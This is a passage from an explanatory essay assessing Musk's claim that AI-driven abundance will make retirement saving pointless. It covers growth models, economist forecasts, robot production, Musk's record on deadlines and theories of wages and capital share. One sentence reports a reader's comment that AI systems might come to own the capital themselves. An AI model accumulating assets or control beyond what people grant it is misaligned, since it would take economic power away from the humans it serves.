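Musk could reply that shares carry votes. If he believes Tesla will build the robots that do most of the world's work, he may want to control it whatever a dollar is worth. He could also say that money still matters until abundance arrives and that he needs it to build the factories. Both replies are reasonable, but neither requires him to keep the wealth for himself, since he could keep the votes and promise the proceeds to other people.

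Musk's charitable giving is a better test of whether he believes his claim than his pay is. Someone who expects money to be meaningless in 2036 has a strong reason to give it away while it can still buy vaccines. Landymore reports that the Musk Foundation has nearly $15 billion in assets and that in 2023 it gave away $421 million less than required. Wanting to control Tesla does not explain this shortfall well. But 2023 was two years before Musk began telling people not to save, so the shortfall is weak evidence of what he believes now.

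The other example is Musk's work in 2025 leading the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump set up to cut federal spending. Dellinger says that DOGE failed to reduce waste and that the national debt rose anyway. He cites estimates that about 300,000 people lost their jobs because of it and that cuts to federal programmes, mostly in health, have led to 780,000 deaths. If AI was about to solve the debt, none of this was necessary. By September 2026 Musk wanted the Treasury to send people money. Barrington (2026), in *Elon Musk Wanted Trillions Cut From Washington*, calls this apparent reversal stranger and more radical than it sounds.

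Musk may have changed his mind, which would not be hypocrisy, though it would be little comfort to those who lost their jobs in the DOGE cuts. He told Walter Isaacson in October that he "came to the conclusion" that only AI and robots could solve the debt, and Dellinger accepts that running DOGE may have led him to that view. The timing fits, because Musk gave his warning about bankruptcy in February 2026, after the cuts.

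He could also argue that the cuts were meant to keep the government solvent until the robots arrived. But that argument would count against his advice that households needn't save, because a family could also run out of money before abundance comes.

All these objections concern whether Musk is sincere, which doesn't settle whether his forecast is correct. But some people believe the forecast mainly because Musk runs companies that develop AI and robots and presumably knows more than they do. Evidence that he doesn't act on it gives them a reason to trust it less. That evidence makes no difference to someone who reached the same conclusion by studying the technology themselves.

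### What he gains if people believe him

Musk's companies sell AI and are developing robots, and their shares are worth more if investors expect both to transform the economy. Lichtenberg makes this point about Khosla as well. It is a good reason to discount Musk's dates, since investors will put more money into a robot they expect to change the world in ten years than in forty.

Financial self-interest is a weaker explanation of what Musk says about saving. Tesla and SpaceX benefit when people put their retirement savings into shares, and a public that stopped saving would buy fewer of them. Musk would gain more by telling people to save and invest the money in robots. The claim that saving is pointless is a poor sales pitch, though it may help him indirectly by making the technology sound powerful.

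Altman and Khosla also gain from enthusiasm about AI, but Altman rejected Musk's claim and Khosla attached a large condition to it. Musk's critics include firms that manage retirement savings, which earn fees on those savings and would lose business if people took his advice. Dismissing everyone with something to gain would exclude most of the experts.

### Who pays if he is wrong?

Dellinger suspects that Musk does not care whether ordinary people live or die. In Dellinger's view, a mistaken forecast would cost Musk nothing, while ordinary people would spend their old age in poverty. Only Musk can say what he cares about, but the claim about cost is easy to check.

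Landymore calculates that Musk could spend $100 million a day for twenty years without coming close to using up his fortune. That comes to $730 billion, which would use up about four-fifths of his $924 billion if the money earned nothing. At a real return of 4 percent, however, $924 billion would earn about $101 million a day, so he could keep spending at that rate indefinitely if he could sell enough shares without lowering their price.

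Saving for retirement has therefore been pointless for Musk for many years, with or without superintelligence. This weakens the charge of hypocrisy, because he isn't saving for his old age while telling others not to. It also makes him a poor guide for people who will depend on their savings.

Musk's wealth does not make his advice wrong, however. Ricketts, who has declared wealth of as much as $293 million, told people to keep saving, and he would not suffer either if his advice turned out badly. The two recommendations differ in the harm each would do if it were mistaken. A worker who follows Ricketts will have missed some holidays if abundance arrives, but one who follows Musk may be unable to pay the rent at 75 if it doesn't.

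Dellinger adds that large employers have made such a mistake more dangerous by replacing fixed pensions with accounts in which workers bear the risk. If Musk were wrong, a retiree with a fixed pension would still receive it as long as the employer or its pension fund remained solvent, but someone with a 401(k) has no guaranteed payment.

### Objections to the forecast itself

Some critics argued that Musk was wrong on the facts, whatever his motives. In TechRadar's *Elon Musk's age of abundance is an AI pipe dream*, Lance Ulanoff objected in July that resources and energy are limited and that AI uses a lot of electricity and water. He also pointed out that one in seven people lives in poverty.

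The objection about limits only partly answers Musk's argument, which requires enough energy to give everyone a good living, far less than an unlimited supply. AI's current electricity use does not show that robots couldn't build more power stations. Poverty is a harder problem for his argument because the world already produces enough food for everyone and people still go hungry, so greater output alone may not reach those who need it. *Kié lesz az MI által teremtett jövő?* ("Who will own the future that AI creates?"), an essay in the Hungarian newspaper Népszava, raises a similar difficulty in its title.

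PCWPlus compared Musk's attitude with that of technology enthusiasts who happily smoke because they expect AI to cure cancer soon. The comparison is unkind but useful, because it holds even if AI succeeds. Someone who thinks a cure is likely within twenty years still has good reason not to smoke, since they might fall ill before it comes or find that it doesn't work for them. The comparison applies less well to someone who is nearly certain of abundance, or so poor that saving would mean going without food or heating today.

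Schrager (2026), in *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement*, rejects Musk's advice but calls herself an AI optimist and thinks the technology could make Americans richer, healthier and more productive. She wrote in January that even AI could not manage "suspending the basic laws of economics". She has bet on the American economy by buying shares in an index fund, a common way to save for retirement.

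## Judging whether abundance could arrive in 10 to 20 years

Musk has never said how much richer people must be before abundance has arrived, but for any given figure, his dates imply a growth rate. If abundance means ten times today's output per person, output per person would have to grow about 12 percent a year to get there by 2046, or about 26 percent a year to get there by 2036, the year Musk gave The Economist. American growth has stayed near 2 percent a year for 150 years, as the Stanford economist Charles Jones notes in *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026). Another twenty years at that rate would make people about 50 percent richer.

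Tenfold is an arbitrary threshold, and some people would settle for less. But even a fourfold rise requires growth of 7 percent a year for twenty years, or 15 percent a year for ten.

These averages also make Musk's dates look more plausible than they are, because growth is unlikely to jump suddenly. The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas point out in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026) that after a slow start, growth must be faster in the later years. If growth stays at 2 percent until 2031, a tenfold rise by 2036 requires about 55 percent a year for the remaining five years.

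A participant in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?* observes that double-digit growth has happened many times, but in countries that were catching up. Those countries could buy machines and copy methods that richer countries already had. The United States would have to invent most of what it needed. The economist Matt Clancy, quoted by the American think tank AEI, calculates that ten years of 20 percent growth would compress about 90 years of technological progress into a decade. A tenfold rise in output over the same period would compress about 116 years.

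People's lives could improve faster than the growth rate suggests. If AI gives everyone free medical advice, they are better off, but measured output may hardly change. Moll and Imas accept that the official figures may miss some of AI's benefits. But the figures do include most of what retirees pay for, such as rent, food and nursing care.

### How growth could become that fast

In an ordinary economy, each extra machine adds less than the last because there are only so many people to work them. A bakery with ten ovens and one baker gains little from an eleventh oven. If a robot can do the baker's job, the owner can buy a robot with each new oven, and the eleventh oven earns as much as the first. Moll and Imas doubt that growth will explode, but they show that this change alone can produce explosive growth in a model they teach to undergraduates.

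The process could reinforce itself. AI that does research can discover better production methods and ways to improve AI. It can also write software and design chips, and its owners can spend the income on more chips to run more copies of it. Each copy takes minutes to make, compared with more than twenty years to train a human researcher.

Robots that build robots would extend this to physical work. Suppose a million robots could build another million in a year, along with the mines, factories and power stations the new robots need. If their number kept doubling every year, there would be about a billion after ten years. If each doubling took two years, reaching a billion would take twenty. Much of the difference between Musk's two dates therefore depends on how quickly robots can reproduce.

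Automating everything would not be enough, however. In a fully automated economy,

growth = share of output invested × output per dollar of capital − share of capital that wears out

*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) assumes that the United States invests 20 percent of its output, owns capital worth 2.5 years of output and loses 5 percent of that capital each year. Each dollar of capital therefore produces 40 cents a year. If machines did all the work at that same productivity, the economy would grow 3 percent a year (0.20 × 0.40 − 0.05). To reach 26 percent without investing more, each dollar of capital would have to produce about $1.55. Machines would therefore have to become much better or cheaper very quickly, which is why so much depends on AI doing research.

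Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, built a model in which economic growth may exceed 20 percent a year once AI has automated 30 percent of tasks. Its researchers also ran a version in which investors are nervous and workers find it hard to change jobs. They concede that no single model can capture every bottleneck, but worry that anyone who keeps adding bottlenecks until growth looks normal is choosing the answer in advance. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites work by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can accelerate without limit despite bottlenecks if automation spreads fast enough.

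### Tasks that hold back the rest

Suppose a hospital has 50 clerks and 50 nurses and treats 100 patients a day, each of whom needs both paperwork and nursing. If AI does all the paperwork instantly, the hospital still treats 100 patients a day until it finds more nurses. If every clerk retrains as a nurse, it can treat 200. Automating half the work can therefore at most double the hospital's output, and a tenfold rise would require automating 90 percent of the work.

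Jones calls the remaining tasks "weak links" because a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. A desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, Jones writes, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive, because people still have to decide what to calculate. In the working-paper version, Jones argues that growth will accelerate greatly only when machines can do the vast majority of these tasks, which delays the large gains.

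Jones and Tonetti put this into a formula. If AI becomes infinitely good at a share s of the economy, output rises by a factor of

(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

where σ measures how easily plenty of one thing can make up for a shortage of another. At zero it cannot do so at all. At one, infinite productivity in a single task would make total output infinite. Jones and Tonetti mainly use 0.3.

Software accounts for about 2 percent of American output, so infinitely good software would raise output by less than 2 percent. Automating all the work that people could do remotely at a computer, which Jones and Tonetti put at a third of the economy, would raise output by less than a fifth. By the same formula, AI would have to automate 99.5 percent of the economy to raise output tenfold. That share depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ), and falls to 90 percent if σ is 0.5.

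These sums are too pessimistic in one respect, because they assume that displaced workers stay idle, when some could move to the weak links, as the clerks did. Jones and Tonetti allow for this in two versions of a fuller simulation. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as computers have, growth exceeds 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. In that version, incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need a person.

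Even the fast version is too slow for Musk's timeline of 10 to 20 years. It starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2 percent, about twice the usual American rate. Income per person is roughly three and a half times its starting level after twenty years, and reaches ten times that level only in the late 2040s.

The simulation relies on history, including ChatGPT's estimates of which tasks people automated in each decade (Jones and Tonetti call this measurement "heroic"). If AI departs from past trends more sharply than computers did, these estimates are little help. Bayesian Investor (2026), a blogger who heard Jones speak, objects that Jones places automation too late, and expects annual growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. If growth rose to 30 percent by then in equal yearly steps from 2 percent today, output would pass ten times its present level in about 2041, too late for Musk's 10-year date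 of 2036 but within his 20-year limit of 2046.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces the disagreement largely to how seriously each side takes weak links. They could agree about what AI will be able to do in 2030 and still disagree about growth, because the last few percent of tasks matter so much.

Many of the likely weak links are physical or legal. AI might design a power station in an afternoon, but builders still have to pour the concrete, which takes about four weeks to reach its rated strength. They also need land, a permit and a connection to the grid. The economists surveyed for the World Economic Forum's *Chief Economists' Outlook* (2026) expect data centres to meet local opposition and raise the cost of utilities. Governments could speed up permits if they wanted abundance badly enough, but residents may object to having a power station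 nearby.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026, that organisations may change more slowly than the technology. They expect AI to be transformative and to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. But they think human and organisational change will determine how soon AI affects the economy. A hospital, for example, has to decide who is responsible when the AI makes a mistake, change its procedures and persuade its staff to follow them. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

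Their argument is stronger against abundance arriving by 2036 than by 2046. A company that refuses to change can lose its customers to a new one that AI has run from the start, and twenty years is long enough for that to happen in many industries. This is less likely in hospitals, schools and government, where the people they serve cannot easily leave and new competitors need permission to open.

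### What forecasters expect

Most economists expect growth far below what Musk's claim requires, even if AI advances rapidly. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts and 38 forecasters with outstanding records. The economists expected annual growth of about 2.5 percent. They saw a 14 percent chance that by 2030 AI would be able to run a business as well as a highly competent chief executive and robots would be able to do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people. Even in that scenario, their median forecast for growth in 2050 was 3.5 percent, with an 80 percent range of 1 to 7 percent.

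The low figure is surprising, since robots that do nearly all industrial tasks should remove many weak links. The economists cited slow adoption, shortages of energy and chips, ageing populations and wars. They may also have stayed too close to familiar numbers, because no rich country has sustained double-digit growth and few people like to forecast anything unprecedented. They answered before the AI breakthroughs of autumn 2026, which might have raised their 14 percent.

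Moll and Imas consider annual growth of 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years. Even that rate would double output in about 15 years. They say they are extremely bullish about AI's abilities, but they think double-digit growth requires several conditions to hold at once. Automation must be fast and reach the whole economy, and AI must speed up research. People must keep spending on things machines make rather than things machines can't, and firms must find buyers and invest. AI-driven cyberattacks must also not destroy much of the gain.

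They have also bet that American output per person will not grow by 15 percent in any year through 2033. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) reports that the economist Arnold Kling read the odds as four to one against such growth. At those odds, betting on it makes sense for anyone who thinks it has more than a 20 percent chance. Musk may think so, since he endorsed a post telling people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s.

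AI companies tend to expect more growth than economists do, but their projections also vary widely. *What will our economic future look like?*, published in September 2026 by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, sets out three scenarios. By 2030, AI has raised American output by 1.6 percent in the modest scenario, 8.3 percent in the substantial one and 32.4 percent in the extreme one, where growth reaches 15 percent a year. At that rate, output would grow tenfold in between sixteen and seventeen years. Jones helped build the model, which leaves out the very capable robots that Musk's argument depends on. Some outside reviewers thought the extreme scenario was a thought experiment, while others thought the model understated how much AI could speed up technological progress.

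Published estimates differ enormously. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* contrasts the views of Daron Acemoglu of MIT and Anton Korinek. Acemoglu projects that AI will raise productivity by a total of 0.71 percent over ten years, while growth in Korinek's scenarios reaches 18 percent a year. Korinek also worked on Anthropic's model.

| Growth a year | Where the figure comes from | Output after 10 years | Output after 20 years |
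|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | American average over 150 years | 1.2 times today's | 1.5 times |
| 2.5% | Economists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
| 3.5% | The same economists, if AI progress is rapid | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| 4.5% | Middle of Moll and Imas's baseline | 1.6 times | 2.4 times |
| 12.2% | Tenfold rise by 2046 | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 15% | Anthropic's extreme scenario | 4 times | 16 times |
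| 25.9% | Tenfold rise by 2036 | 10 times | 100 times |

Some of these figures are for total output rather than output per person, but the American population grows too slowly for the difference to matter much.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that forecasts from prediction markets and from models based on computing power now centre on the 2030s for AI that matches people at most mental work. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2116 for the full automation of jobs. Both dates had moved much closer in a single year, so they are probably too late. The 69-year gap suggests that many researchers doubted that employers would use machines as soon as they could.

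### What had happened by late 2026

Musk's predictions about intelligence look much better than they did a year earlier. Retraction Watch reported that on 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts in which an unreleased model solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems. Of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics, 32 were solved in six months, more than between 1992 and 2025, according to a count by the LessWrong user djbinder in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026). AI can clearly do more than repeat what people already know.

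AI is also doing more of the work of building AI. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI reported that its agents completed an estimated 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of tasks that involved writing the code that serves models to users. The share of tasks completed doubled in seven months, which is what the start of a self-reinforcing process would look like, but people still have to do the tasks that agents fail at, and those could hold back the rest.

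The economy has changed much less. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports that American workers' output per hour grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent that quarter. Quarterly figures are noisy, and the increase over the full year was 2.1 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. In manufacturing, where one might expect robots to help first, the quarterly rate was 0.3 percent.

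AI may have caused little of even that growth. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve (2026) found that AI's effect on productivity appeared small so far and that the recent improvement probably had causes older than generative AI. They did most of their analysis by June. They also found that most firms used AI little or not at all, which leaves plenty of room for growth as more firms adopt it but also supports the view that organisations change slowly.

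Jason Furman, who was President Obama's chief economist, estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centres had raised American output by about 0.3 percent, or 0.6 percent with the effect of the stock market boom. Most of the money goes on imports. He called the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large". Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) reports that macroeconomists expect growth to continue but think a collapse in AI spending is the most likely cause of the next recession.

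Weak productivity figures in 2026 are poor evidence against abundance in 2046. Factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors, and some economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expect a similar delay with AI. But the figures are strong evidence against abundance in 2036, because growth has little time to rise from 2 percent to the rates Musk's claim requires. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports that Anthropic's economists think the next year or two could show which path the economy is on.

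### Robots

Humanoid robots are further behind than AI. Tesla has postponed customer deliveries of Optimus until late 2027 because of problems with the robot's hands, durability and AI, as Lambert reports in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (2026). The Chinese carmaker XPeng and the American robot maker Boston Dynamics face the same difficulties, so bad management doesn't fully explain Tesla's delay. Hands matter because most of the physical work still left to people, from wiring a house to washing a patient, requires them.

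Tesla is nevertheless preparing to build robots in large numbers. Yicai's *特斯拉人形机器人产线双线推进* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's July results, says Tesla plans a line in California that could make a million robots a year and one in Texas that could eventually make 10 million. The first robots will collect training data rather than go to customers. Musk called this the hardest production increase Tesla has attempted, since almost every part is new and many have no existing suppliers. Tesla reportedly asked suppliers to be ready for 2,000 to 2,500 robots a week by the end of 2026.

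At 2,500 a week, Tesla would make 130,000 robots a year. If the world made that many in 2027 and doubled production every year, the total would reach the billion that Musk expects in 2039, when factories would be making more than 500 million a year. The car industry, after more than a century, makes about 90 million vehicles a year. Robots that build robots might make such growth possible, but Tesla's current robots still have trouble with their hands.

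A tenfold rise by 2036 therefore looks very unlikely. It is possible by 2046, but only with capable robots within a few years, very rapid production after that, and few persistent weak links. Most of the forecasts above put growth well below the necessary rate, and the exceptions come mainly from people who expect nearly all work to be automated by about 2040.

### Musk's record

Musk has often been wrong about dates. GeekWeek's *Roboty i AI zlikwidują pieniądz do 2036 r. Utopia według Elona Muska* lists several examples. In 2019 he said that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the roads in 2020. In May 2026 Tesla had 42 registered in Texas, while Waymo had 577 there. In 2015 he expected fully self-driving cars in about three years, in 2016 he called the problem essentially solved, and in 2018 he moved the date to 2019. Tesla still doesn't sell a fully self-driving car to private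 buyers. In 2011 he predicted that SpaceX would put a person on Mars within 10 to 12 years.

GeekWeek lists only failures, which makes Musk's record look worse than it is. In 2017 he promised to install a giant battery in South Australia within 100 days of signing the contract or give it away, and Tesla finished on time. He said in 2014 that Tesla would make 500,000 cars a year by 2020, and it did, though it missed the earlier deadline of 2018 that he later set. SpaceX's Falcon Heavy rocket, which he had promised for 2013, flew successfully in 2018. Many experts had doubted that these companies would survive.

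Musk's predictions seem to be most accurate when his engineers already know roughly how to build something and need to build more of it, and least accurate when he assumes that an unsolved problem will soon be solved, as with self-driving cars and Mars. His prediction of abundance is mostly of the second kind, since nobody has yet built a robot that can do most physical work.

His AI forecasts fall in between. In March 2024 he wrote that AI would probably be smarter than any single person in 2025, and smarter than everyone combined by 2029. The 2025 date was too early, although by late 2026 AI had overtaken the best mathematicians at many problems. By July 2026 he was saying that AI may surpass the sum of human intelligence within five years, so the 2029 date had slipped by up to two years in a little over two years.

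If Musk is right but early, as Bessent thinks, a saver needs to know how early. Falcon Heavy took about three times as long as Musk had predicted, and self-driving cars have already taken more than three times as long. If abundance takes three times as long as the ten years he predicts, it will arrive in 2056.

A 52-year-old man might plan to retire in 2041, fifteen years from now, and want $20,000 a year on top of his public pension. At a real return of 4 percent, he would need about $89,000 at retirement if abundance arrived in 2046 and $222,000 if it arrived in 2056. Without abundance, he would need about $312,000 for a 25-year retirement.

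So even if abundance arrives in 2056 and reaches everyone, he still needs more than 70 percent of what he would have needed without it. If he stops saving now because of the 2036 date, he won't know the date was wrong until five years before he retires.

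## Judging who would receive the gains

If governments made no new payments, a person who owned nothing could share in abundance only by earning wages. Those wages would depend partly on the labour share, the part of national income paid to people for their work. The rest goes to the owners of capital as profit, interest and rent. The podcaster Patel, who interviewed Musk in February, said in June 2026 that workers had received about 60 percent of national income for hundreds of years.

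Suppose national income is 100, of which workers receive 60 and owners 40. AI then raises income tenfold, to 1,000, while the labour share falls to 6 percent. Workers still receive 60, but owners now receive 940. These figures are adjusted for inflation, so they already account for cheaper goods made by robots. The average worker therefore earns the same as before, even though national income has grown tenfold.

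Retired people without savings are in a worse position because they earn no wages. Social Security would not keep up with the economy either. If its 12.4 percent tax applied to all wages, it would raise about 7.4 both before and after the boom.

The labour share could fall a long way without making workers poorer. If workers receive 60 out of a total income of 100 today, and total income grows tenfold to 1,000, a 30 percent share would give them 300, five times as much as they get now. They would be worse off only if their share fell below 6 percent. So people who expect owners to take most of the gains and people who expect wages to rise could both be right.

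### How easily machines replace people

Economists often describe production with a constant-elasticity production function:

Y = A × [a × K^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ]^(1 ÷ ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, A is the general level of technology and a is the weight on capital. Output comes from a mix of machines and people, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one can replace the other. (Jones and Tonetti's σ measured substitution between tasks.) Albrecht (2026) gives an example in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*. If wages rise 10 percent relative to the cost of equipment, and firms respond by using 20 percent more equipment per worker, the elasticity is about 2.

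If workers and machines each earn what the last one hired adds to output, then

owners' income ÷ workers' income = (a ÷ (1 − a)) × (K ÷ L)^((σ − 1) ÷ σ)

When σ is below one, the last exponent is negative, so owners' share shrinks as they accumulate machines. This would happen if a bakery with one baker bought an eleventh oven. When σ is above one, the exponent is positive and owners' share grows. When σ is exactly one, their share stays the same.

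The table starts from the same economy of 100, keeps the number of workers and the technology fixed, and adds capital.

| Elasticity (σ) | Capital | National income | Workers receive | Owners receive | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Today's | 100 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 10 times | 156 | 146 | 10 | 94% |
| 1 | 10 times | 251 | 151 | 100 | 60% |
| 2 | 10 times | 348 | 112 | 236 | 32% |
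| Infinite | 10 times | 460 | 60 | 400 | 13% |
| Infinite | 23.5 times | 1,000 | 60 | 940 | 6% |

At an elasticity of 2, the labour share almost halves, but workers earn nearly twice as much as before. The bottom row shows the tenfold example, in which a machine can replace a person at any job and owners have 23.5 times as much capital.

Adding more machines never reduces total wages in this model. Wages can fall only if the technology changes, for example when AI learns to do a job that previously needed a person.

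The historical evidence puts σ below one. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, by Trammell and Patel, cites a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour in the United States. It adds that owners' share of income in rich countries has usually stayed between 20 and 40 percent, although it recently reached 44 percent in American business outside farming. Alex Imas told Patel that some of the apparent fall in the labour share may reflect accounting changes.

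These estimates are based on machines that needed people to operate, repair or build them. Computers and electronics look highly automated, but Philip Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, told Patel that owners receive only about half of the income from making them once the whole supply chain is included. The estimates are good evidence about how more machines like today's would affect wages, but weak evidence about robots that could run a mine, a chip factory and a delivery service without human help.

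### Why savings might matter more

The prospect of such robots has led some people to the opposite conclusion from Musk's. At present, talent is hard to buy, because a rich investor has to find a brilliant engineer, recognise that she is brilliant and persuade her to take the job. But the investor can run as many copies of an AI engineer as they can buy chips for. Money would therefore buy more than it does now, and a clever person without money would lose the usual way of earning it. On this view, people should acquire capital while others still want to pay for their work.

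A common reply, based on marginal utility, is that a person with two thousand robots probably lives no better than a person with one thousand. That is a good reason for someone who will have a thousand robots either way not to save, but it does not apply to someone who would have none without savings.

Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel published a more detailed version of the case for capital in December 2025. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth becomes more concentrated because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think Piketty was wrong about the past, when the elasticity was below one and each additional machine reduced what the others earned. They compare this with a desert in which a few people own every oasis. If the owners dig new ones until the desert becomes a swamp, the price of water falls so far that together they earn less than before.

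They argue that this correction stops once machines can do all the work. Robots remain useful no matter how many there are, and owners' share of income approaches 100 percent. Unless governments tax capital heavily, almost everything eventually belongs to the people who were richest when the change came, or to their heirs, especially those who save the most.

The change would also stop ordinary people from becoming owners of capital by saving. Today, a nurse with no inheritance can put part of her wages into a pension fund and own a reasonable amount of capital by 65. If wages stay the same while capital incomes grow more than twentyfold, a nurse who starts saving after that growth can never catch up with one who started before it. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, warn that AI could leave people with little savings unable to support themselves.

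But Trammell and Patel mostly discuss relative wealth, which is different from having enough to live decently. In a note added later, they say that under full automation "absolute wages may even be very high". Someone who wants a warm flat and enough to eat needs a certain amount of money, whatever fraction of the world economy it is. The difference affects how to invest as well as how much. Trammell and Patel recommend unusually risky investments for people who want a noticeable share of the future economy, although "you will probably go bust". That would be bad advice for someone saving to pay the rent at 80.

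Albrecht accepts that AI could raise owners' share but doubts that it would reach 100 percent. That would require either machines that replace people perfectly at everything or capital that keeps growing without limit. Capital can keep growing only if each additional machine earns more than it costs to own. AI hardware quickly becomes obsolete, so it might lose 30 percent of its value a year. If savers also want a 3 percent return for waiting, each dollar of hardware has to earn 33 cents a year. Once new machines earn less than that, owners stop adding to their stock of machines, and their share might settle at 70 or 80 percent.

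If this reply is correct, workers would gain much more. If owners' share stopped at 70 percent after tenfold growth, workers would get 300 rather than 60. A retired person with no savings would benefit less, because they have no wages in either case. Rapid obsolescence also hurts small investors, because a fund that owns last year's data centres loses money when better ones open.

A reader commenting on Trammell and Patel's essay argues that AI systems would end up owning the capital, because they would know better than people which new assets were worth having. If so, savings might not protect anyone for long. That is a reason not to rely entirely on shares, but people who own nothing would be no safer.

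### What could happen to wages

Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, is more reassuring about the amount people would earn, though not about their share of income. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), he models an economy in which computers, with robots attached where necessary, could do any job given enough computing power. He divides work into bottlenecks, such as producing energy, which must expand for the economy to grow, and accessory work, such as fine dining, which need not. Computers eventually do every kind of bottleneck work. People can do it too, or they can specialise in accessory work that is not worth automating.

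A worker then earns at most what it would cost to have a computer do the same job. If replacing a plumber for an hour takes computing power that could otherwise produce $40 of goods, the plumber can earn at most $40 an hour. The economy keeps growing by adding chips, but this does not make an hour of the plumber's work more valuable. Wages stop growing, and their share of income falls towards zero, as in the bottom rows of the table.

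Restrepo also argues that total wages would not fall below their level before AI. If they did, workers could move to a zone without AI and keep producing what they did before. The argument fails if they need land or energy that AI companies have bought up. It applies only to workers as a group, so a translator could lose most of her income while a plumber gained. The comparison is also with an economy that has no computing power, so wages could rise for years with AI's help and then fall a long way without dropping below that economy's level.

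Anton Korinek and the economist Donghyun Suh described such a rise and fall in 2024. In their model, AI automates simple tasks first and harder ones later, while investment in machines makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. Wages depend on which process is faster. If there are always enough harder tasks for people to move to, wages can rise forever. If there is a limit to what people can do and AI reaches it, wages collapse. Wages can also fall earlier if automation pushes workers into the remaining tasks faster than investment raises the value of those tasks. In the scenarios where AI can do everything within 20 years or within five, wages rise for a while and then collapse, sooner in the five-year scenario.

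A good pay rise in 2030 would therefore be poor evidence that wages will still be high in 2045. But it would be a good opportunity to save, and a worker who waits until 50 to start may find that the well-paid years are over.

Imas, who also directs research on the economics of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, offered Patel a more hopeful possibility, that people may pay extra for some services because a person provides them. AI might read a patient's scans, choose the drugs and fill in the insurance forms, but the patient may still want a doctor to explain the diagnosis. Imas calls such work the relational sector. It could employ many people, because it would include even doctors whose only remaining task is explaining diagnoses.

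He and his colleagues tested this preference by asking people how much of their own money they would pay for an art print. When there was only one copy, people offered much more if a human had made it. When there were 500 copies, they offered much less for the human print, while their offers for the AI print did not change. Buyers apparently valued a connection to the artist. This supports Imas's view that people care who made something, but it also suggests that the premium depends on rarity, so handmade pottery may not be worth much if millions of former office workers start making it.

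Trammell thinks spending on human work will probably become a negligible share of the economy, though he told Patel that the future could go either way. He imagines a Mongolian economist centuries ago who expected people to get all the yurts and yoghurt they could use and then spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented thousands of new things to buy, and singers still receive a tiny share of spending.

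A small share could still mean good pay. If people spent a fifth of an income of 1,000 on human work, workers would receive 200, more than three times what they get now. But singers earn a decent wage today partly because anyone who hires them has to compete with offices and schools. That competition would disappear if machines did those other jobs. The richest people may also spend little on human services. As Patel pointed out, Mark Zuckerberg may hire martial arts instructors, but he keeps most of his wealth in Meta, which builds data centres.

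### Jobs and pay so far

AI had done little visible damage to employment as a whole by mid-2026. Imas told Patel in June that in a recent Yale Budget Lab report on the whole economy, "you really have to squint to see anything happening". He also said the share of Americans of prime working age who had jobs was the highest on record apart from 2000. Demand for senior software developers had, if anything, increased. Companies were still hiring more junior developers, but at a slower pace than the earlier trend.

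Erik Brynjolfsson and two Stanford colleagues had found a clearer effect on young workers in August 2025, using American payroll records. Employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed jobs. Older workers in the same jobs had seen no such fall, and the change was mostly in hiring and employment rather than pay.

There is less evidence on pay. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard matched surveys of 25,000 Danish workers with official records and reported in 2025 that chatbots had made no significant difference to earnings or hours. They ruled out average effects larger than 1 percent. But their data ended in 2024, when AI could do far less on its own.

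These findings fit the old pattern in which machines make workers more productive. They do not show what happens once machines can do whole jobs, and Korinek and Suh's model would produce similar figures in the years before wages collapse. But they count against quitting work or no longer saving now on the assumption that AI has already made wages obsolete.

Wages may also fall before unemployment rises. US telephone companies took about 20 years, from 1920 to 1940, to replace operators with technology that already existed. According to Imas, the operators found other work, but at lower pay. He worries that such a slow decline would alarm politicians less than a sudden rise in unemployment. Lower pay also leaves a household with less to save, so it could miss out on owning capital even if no one in it is ever out of work for long.

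### Who owns shares now

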